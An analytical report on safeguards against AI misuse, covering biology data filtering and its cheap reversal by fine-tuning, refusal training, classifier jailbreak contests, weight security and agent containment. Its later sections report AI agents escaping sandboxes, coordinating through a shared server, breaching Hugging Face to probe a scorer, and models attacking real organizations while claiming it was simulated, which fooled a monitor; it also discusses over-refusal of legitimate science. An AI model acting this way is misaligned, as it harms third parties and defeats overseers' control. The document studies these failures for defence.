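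Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well data filtering works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. On one task, predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as unfiltered models did for viral proteins, but nearly as much for other proteins. Most of the loss in performance on viral proteins was in the retrovirus family, which includes HIV, and there was hardly any in the family that includes influenza.

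Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but the cost would have to be far higher to deter anyone with a serious plan.

### What it takes to restore the knowledge

The studies report very different amounts of fine-tuning:

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What was removed | Fine-tuning to restore it |
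|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million tokens after filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | 92 million tokens after gradient masking or strict filtering; 13 million after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens after filtering with suppression; 0.10 million after filtering alone; 0.15 million after filtering with unlearning |
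| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

The rows are hard to compare because each study used a different endpoint. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped when their model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The ratios within each study are more informative than the totals.

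These amounts would all cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable data were available. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and expect getting the data to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and compiling truly dangerous material would take scarcer expertise. The difficulty of getting data may stop a lone attacker with a biology degree and no experience of training models, but one skilled person could restore the knowledge and share the model with others. A safeguard on open weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it, whereas most of the attackers in Righetti's model are far less capable.

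Slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded data but does not determine how fast the model would learn from such data later. In the paper's experiments, rescaling some of the weights changed the speed of relearning without changing the model's output.

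### What a filtered model can still look up or work out

A model can use a fact it hasn't memorized if someone gives it the relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the information, so can the attacker, and the model then adds little. I find this convincing for isolated facts, but less so for troubleshooting, where an expert's value lies in applying scattered facts to one failed experiment.

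A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Most evidence so far, however, suggests that greater size does not help models make up for filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in experiments by Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, and stayed about the same on medical questions in Glarou and Jaggi's. But those models were small and answered without long chains of reasoning, and nobody has published the same comparison for frontier models.

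The damage to useful biology looks modest in these tests, but they mostly measure exam questions and text prediction, so they would not show whether a model had become less useful to a vaccine researcher. With removable modules, developers could give vetted researchers the full model. A company that keeps its weights private could also train one filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. The filtered model's ability to use dangerous information from texts it is given, otherwise a weakness, would then help those users.

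These methods suit biology better than the other routes to catastrophe. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer will remove. Roland and colleagues could switch off a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could hack, and they warn that closely entangled abilities may be impossible to separate. Filtering also does little to change what a model is willing to do. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, so it offers little protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions. Filtering need not interfere with refusal training, though. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one.

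### The open-model lag

If every company with private weights guarded its models perfectly, attackers would wait for an unguarded open-weight model of the same ability. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many capability tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. If that lag held, an open-weight model with cyber skills like those of OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, would arrive around March or April 2027.

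There is no comparable figure for help with biological weapons. If we assume the general lag of four months and Righetti's hypothetical 12,000 additional deaths a year, perfect safeguards on closed models alone would avert about 4,000 expected deaths in all. After that, attackers could switch to open models, and the safeguards would prevent no further deaths at that level of capability. The delay is still worth having, particularly if others use it to stockpile vaccines or repair software. The true delay could be longer if open developers tune their models to the public tests, or if attackers are slow to notice a better tool exists. There seems to be no study of how many attackers would switch.

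The same displacement undermines filtering by a single open-weight developer. If four of five equally capable open models lack the dangerous knowledge, an attacker can download the fifth. Expense is a weak reason not to filter, since filtering takes about 1 percent of the training compute and O'Brien and colleagues have published their code. Some developers do filter. OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies are too secretive about pre-training for outsiders to know what they do, and O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed how much it removed or how well the filter worked. Outsiders can at least test the filtered model when its weights are open.

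## Refusals, classifiers and vetted access

A company that keeps its model's weights private can leave dangerous biological knowledge in the model, so that vaccine researchers benefit from it, and control which answers reach which users. Developers do this by training the model to refuse some requests, running classifiers over the traffic, watching for suspicious accounts and checking who the users are. These safeguards depend on telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones, which is often hard in biology.

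### Refusal training

Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer collects requests the model should decline and similar-looking ones it should answer, then adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply to each more likely. People write or rank some of the replies. A model can also grade replies against written principles, a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. The harmless examples are essential because a model trained only on refusals would probably decline any request that mentioned a virus.

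Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak may still draw it out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying only on its own training, blocked 14 percent of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so the model would refuse a much larger share of plain harmful requests. With open weights, an attacker can skip the jailbreak and fine-tune the refusals away, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card warns.

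Companies also differ widely in what their models refuse when nobody tries to trick them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 questions written by biologists to 52 models. They judged that models should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for general users and should answer the other 144 for everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the hazardous questions and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent. Most models answered every question on one hazardous theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety.

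These scores describe the whole service, because Marshall and colleagues counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. An outside test of refusals can also be out of date within weeks. When they repeated the test on four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, three had changed substantially. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, and its refusals, which had previously come from the model, now came almost entirely from a filter around it. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent.

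### The first Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier gives the developer a second chance to stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. Anthropic's system starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how the list becomes a filter:

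1. A language model without refusal training writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category.
2. Software translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, to make the examples more varied.
3. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and train two classifiers on the whole collection.
4. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

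If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model. Lowering the classifiers' threshold for blocking an answer stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers, and the best-known results come from different versions. It tested the prototype with a bug bounty, which offered cash rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

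A later version, which focused on chemical weapons, was much less restrictive. In the test with 10,000 artificial prompts, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Later descriptions often give the 0.38 figure as the total refusal rate, but it is an increase over the model's existing rate.

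Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. In some ways the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory whether the advice worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while the operator of a live service could repair a weakness or investigate an account that kept setting off the filter.

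### A cheap check before an expensive one

The system's successor uses less computation by reserving the more compute-intensive classifier for suspicious conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a "linear probe" to screen conversations first. As the guarded model writes, the probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a publicly available model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

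Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's scores for harm were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag.

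In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial that records what a filter would do. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, a classifier based on a smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5. This classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer may look innocent on its own. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. In the trial, the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal.

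According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new classifier system would add roughly 1 percent to the computing used by the model it guards, if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the research paper, where the new system uses 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. The previous generation added 23.7 percent, and 3.5 percent of that is about 0.8 percent, though the guarded models were different.

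The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's figure suggests. Anthropic describes the final design's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues set up for comparison refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, under 0.04 percent. The final design's main gain was a much lower running cost with similar or better protection.

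### What the red-teaming showed

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the successor, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got answers to all eight in that much detail, so nobody found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers are evidently a serious obstacle for someone with only a few days and no experience of attacking AI systems.

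The evidence that the successor is harder to break than its predecessor is weaker. The previous generation had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they are not, because one person may spend hundreds of them developing a single method. The successor is probably stronger, but one discovery is too few to estimate by how much.

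The result also depends on who attempts the jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. Experts outside the programme then found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final design may be harder for such experts too, but a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't rule out success by a better-equipped team, which a weapons programme could fund. A lone attacker might wait until somebody publishes a working method, so the speed of repairs matters as well as the safeguard's initial strength.

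Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks that had worked against the previous generation of classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Bad advice can ruin months of laboratory work, particularly for a novice who can't recognize it. The researchers nevertheless expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The target questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the tests provide no evidence about cyberattacks.

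### Running costs

Developers have published several figures for the computing cost of their safeguards, and each is a percentage of something different.

| Reported cost | What it pays for | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | Anthropic's first practical classifiers, 2025 | Computing needed to run the unguarded model |
| About 1% | Their successor, 2026 | Computing for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
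| Close to 5%, in some models | Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons | Total inference costs |
| Up to 16%, in some launches | OpenAI's "safety reasoning" | Total compute |
| Roughly 20% | OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models, 2026 | Inference compute being monitored |

Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. The 5 percent figure comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that the classifiers cut into the company's margins. He does not name the models it applies to. His figure is compatible with the 1 percent estimate for the new design, because those models may have used older classifiers or been small. A classifier of a given size adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model.

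TechInformed reports OpenAI's figure of 16 percent in its coverage of models that OpenAI released for others to use as safety classifiers. These models reason through a written policy before judging a piece of content, which takes far more computing than a probe. TechInformed notes that the delay and expense can make it impractical to run them all the time, so OpenAI recommends using light filters to select which content the reasoning model checks. Anthropic's design similarly runs a check that needs little computing before one that needs more.

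The 20 percent is mostly compute used to monitor AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure covers training and evaluation runs in which the most capable models use tools, plus all use of Astra. Monitors read the model's step-by-step reasoning and its internal activations, then pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. This figure should not be added to the compute used by a biology filter or compared directly with it. Blocking answers about weapons can now take very little compute, while supervising a capable agent still takes a lot.

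These percentages exclude spending on staff and red-teaming, and the value of the legitimate work that filters block. That lost work may be worth much more than the computing bill, and users bear most of the loss.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Almost any test produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare enough. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500,000 flags in a billion exchanges. Suppose that 100 of the billion are dangerous. If the classifier catches all of them, one flag in 5,000 is correct, and if it misses half, one in 10,000 is. Even with 10,000 dangerous exchanges, at most one flag in 50 would be correct.

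Human reviewers could not easily separate the real cases from the false alarms. At five minutes per flag, 500,000 flags take about 42,000 hours, or about a year's work for 23 people. If the billion exchanges were a single week's traffic, the company would need about 1,200 reviewers. They would also have to know enough biology to recognize a dangerous request, and stay alert through thousands of false alarms for each real case. It makes more sense to let the software block individual answers, since wrongly blocking one does little harm, and to reserve human reviewers for decisions such as banning a user or informing the authorities.

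Looking at accounts instead of single exchanges removes many accidental flags. Suppose the billion exchanges come from 5 million people with 200 each, and that harmless exchanges set off the filter at random. Only about 770 people would have three or more flags, and reviewers could examine them all. Someone planning an attack would probably ask many related questions and show up in that group. So would a virologist, whose questions set off the filter because of their subject rather than at random. Account monitoring is therefore good at clearing a novelist who once asked about anthrax, but much less good at telling a dangerous biologist from an honest one.

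The average refusal rate obscures this burden on scientists. If biology made up 1 percent of traffic and received all the flags, one biology exchange in 20 would be blocked. The true distribution isn't public, but there are signs of such a concentration. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous questions, answered only 76.3 percent of the permitted ones, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Its mistaken refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary, such as general virology, rather than extending to biology as a whole.

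More protection need not mean more false refusals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points, its answers to permitted questions changed by no more than about 2 points. But it started with fairly weak protection and may have had easy improvements left. The strictest models have fewer, so for them, distinguishing better between users may help more than distinguishing better between questions.

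A ban, by contrast, cuts a user off from everything. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of policy violations. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of these, about one in ten. The error rate across all bans could be lower or higher. Many banned accounts are presumably fakes whose owners never appeal, but some people with a good case may not appeal either.

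### What monitoring caught

In September 2026, Anthropic published five biological cases drawn from activity it had disrupted since the previous December. The company says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it knows of no private company that had previously disclosed evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. All five cases involved working scientists who had evaded controls that exclude users in certain regions. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

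The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists through disguised connections, and banned the associated accounts. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer also built a feature that redirected requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them.

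That feature is evidence of displacement, and Marshall and colleagues' results suggest how easy displacement can be. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of their 398 hazardous questions. The researchers checked only whether a model provided what was requested, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so a strict model may still be more useful to an attacker than a permissive but weaker one.

Displacement also happened between Anthropic's own models. In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. The two models refused only 28 and 41 percent of the hazardous questions in Marshall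 and colleagues' test. Leaving weak models lightly guarded is reasonable as long as they are too weak to be much help in causing a catastrophe, but the developer has to keep checking that this is still true.

In the other cases, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Such vagueness could conceal a weapons project, but it could equally protect a patent or satisfy a cautious employer.

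A wider search of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic seems right to call the cases evidence of state-linked dual-use research and persistent attempts to evade its controls, not of an imminent biological threat. The cases can't show how much Anthropic missed, because it selected the most notable ones from the activity it had detected.

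Cyber misuse leaves less doubt about intent, but monitoring often came too late to prevent harm. The same report describes criminals who used Claude to steal data and extort companies, and a group whose activity matched Russian state espionage and that stole mail and other records before Anthropic disrupted it. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. Banning an account after a theft can prevent the next one, but a ban would achieve very little after the release of a pandemic virus, so biological safeguards have to rely more on blocking help in advance.

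Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what people ask. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not store their conversations. These agreements protect trade secrets and medical information, but the platform in the chikungunya case used one to hide its traffic. After the bans, its customers could still reach Claude through partners that had such agreements.

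### Vetted access

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In such a programme, the developer relaxes some filters for accounts it has vetted, keeps enough data to investigate them later and can withdraw access.

Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access for biology. Everyone should get answers about ordinary biology, including general questions about dangerous subjects. Verified researchers should also get help with dual-use methods such as engineering viruses. The most hazardous material, such as detailed help with obtaining dangerous pathogens, should be closed even to most scientists, except for closely vetted biosecurity specialists who test the safeguards. This is more precise than giving approved users a model without safeguards, since a vaccine researcher rarely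 needs the most dangerous material.

Anthropic made its biology safeguards considerably stricter in 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use research questions because it could no longer rule out that its models gave sophisticated users meaningful help. Legitimate researchers now have more to gain from a trusted-user programme. Anthropic says other companies have taken similar steps with their frontier biology capabilities.

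The case for vetting is easier to see in cybersecurity, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. A filter strict enough to hinder criminals will also hinder people who repair software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, security professionals can verify their identity in return for fewer restrictions on defensive work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. It lets chosen organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software, while the general public has no access to the model.

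Anthropic says in its September report that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. That is encouraging, but a small group of selected organizations offers few opportunities for misuse, so the result is weak evidence of how vetting would work with thousands of members. A larger programme would help more defenders but also create more accounts to steal. Criminals described in the report used an access key stolen from one company to attack other organizations for about three weeks. A thief who stole a vetted user's key would also get the relaxed filters.

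Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how much vetting could reduce the risk from lone biological attackers. In his main scenario, AI help adds about 0.060 releases a year, about 0.006 of them by people with laboratory PhDs in biology. If all of those PhDs passed the checks and received full help while everyone else received none, vetting would still remove about 90 percent of the added risk, provided that nobody shared an account or found another model. Most of the benefit comes from excluding people without specialist training, which doesn't require judging anyone's motives.

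The calculation leaves out states and larger groups, and the scientists in Anthropic's cases were closer to those. A credible institution and a plausible project would not have resolved the doubts about these scientists, because several already had both. Vetting also disadvantages honest scientists outside well-known institutions, or in countries the company does not serve, who may be unable to prove their purpose at all.

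## Securing model weights and containing AI agents

Filters, account bans and identity checks run on the developer's computers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without them, and can fine-tune it to remove refusals or restore knowledge filtered out of its training data, just as with an open-weight model. But when weights are stolen, other people may not know that the thief has them.

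How much a thief gains from stealing a model's weights depends on how good open-weight models are. If those models stay as far behind the frontier as they are now, a single theft gives a head start of only a few months, but a thief who keeps access to the developer's network can take each new model as it appears and stay ahead. Running a frontier model also requires a lot of expensive hardware. Unless the thief publishes the weights, theft therefore adds more to the risk from states and organized groups than to the risk from the lone attackers in Righetti's model.

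### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines five levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop, and each level adds to the measures of the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Kinds of measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as strong logins and up-to-date software |
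| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good corporate security; weights on servers only, not on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few copies of the weights; few people with access; monitoring of staff |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations | Strict limits on outgoing data; hardware that protects the weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks cut off from the outside world; heavy physical security |

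Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report, co-written by the security company's chief executive, that identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. To stop a given attacker, a developer has to block every method that attacker could use, because even excellent encryption does not stop someone who bribes an engineer with access.

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, copying the file out takes more than 11 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second it takes about three years. But the cap has to be high enough for the model's answers to reach paying customers.

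Protecting the weights does not stop a rival from stealing the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to this knowledge and lists 44 attack routes. The knowledge is harder to isolate than a file of weights because it exists in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation.

Developers' public statements are hard to place on the scale. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its own ASL-3 standard, which covers both misuse and theft of the weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the company says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" presumably excludes the strongest state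 programmes, so the claim falls short of SL5 and probably of SL4. Yet Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Practice may be looser in places, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that AI developers' researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

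Much of the burden of the highest security level may come from slower work rather than equipment. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure for that loss. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. Its broader list of security improvements is due by July 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on this schedule the models most worth stealing could still exist before the protections are in place.

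In an essay for the think tank IFP, some of the RAND report's authors propose a national effort, with government help, to reach SL5, partly because AI will make less well-resourced attackers more capable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, meant to keep research there productive.

### How containment works

An AI agent working inside a company can do some of the same damage as a dishonest employee. Anthropic now lists both theft of model weights and its own models breaking out of its systems as security risks. Containment limits what an agent can access, regardless of how its training leads it to behave.

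A sandbox keeps damage from reaching other systems, and narrow permissions give the agent only the passwords and tools that its task requires. If each agent has its own password, a stolen one gives access to little. Limits on which network addresses the agent can contact have to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent that takes over the sandbox could switch off anything within it. Monitoring programs check commands, network traffic and the model's written reasoning, then alert staff or block the next step. Staff also need a quick way to stop a run, or every run of the same kind.

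These barriers matter most in cyber tests, where developers switch off the classifiers to measure what a model can do. Containment then has to hold against a model whose task is to break into computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test of this kind, called ExploitGym, in July 2026. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. But all the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and until early July many of them used the same password for it. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI describes how the agents used this server to exchange messages and, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet.

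The warning signs began in May, when agents in training left notes for one another on the server and an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

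OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used passwords that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

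Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers, but METR concludes that the agents were mainly after information about the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

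According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

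METR's account of the agents' behaviour is only partly independent. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand full transcripts and about $400,000 of free computing credits, but relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the study, so the explanation of why containment failed comes mainly from OpenAI.

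### Breaches at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

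In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization but stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic later reran parts of the exercise.

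Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth breach, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August and disclosed in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The office of US Rep. Casar argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. The timing supports this, as the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

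Closing the internet connection would have prevented these four breaches, but some tests require internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, though that count is not limited to break-ins.

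Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, whose written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were too willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A new monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

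### Failures of knowledge or of spending

Some of the problems were new. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the software flaws, and the company calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. Anthropic had never tested how its models behave when an exercise has no permitted solution and gives mixed signals about whether it is real.

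The basic precautions were well known, however. Checking that a sandbox has no internet connection is routine and must take little effort compared with running 141,006 tests. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation, because a co-author of RAND's report on weight security led the company that supplied the environment. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It made a comparable mistake with its biological safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

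A simple shortage of money doesn't explain the failures either. Anthropic and OpenAI had both put their effort where they expected the danger to be. From April 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. In that effort it overlooked the tests, especially those in outside companies' environments. OpenAI had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but had concentrated on internal coding agents rather than research runs.

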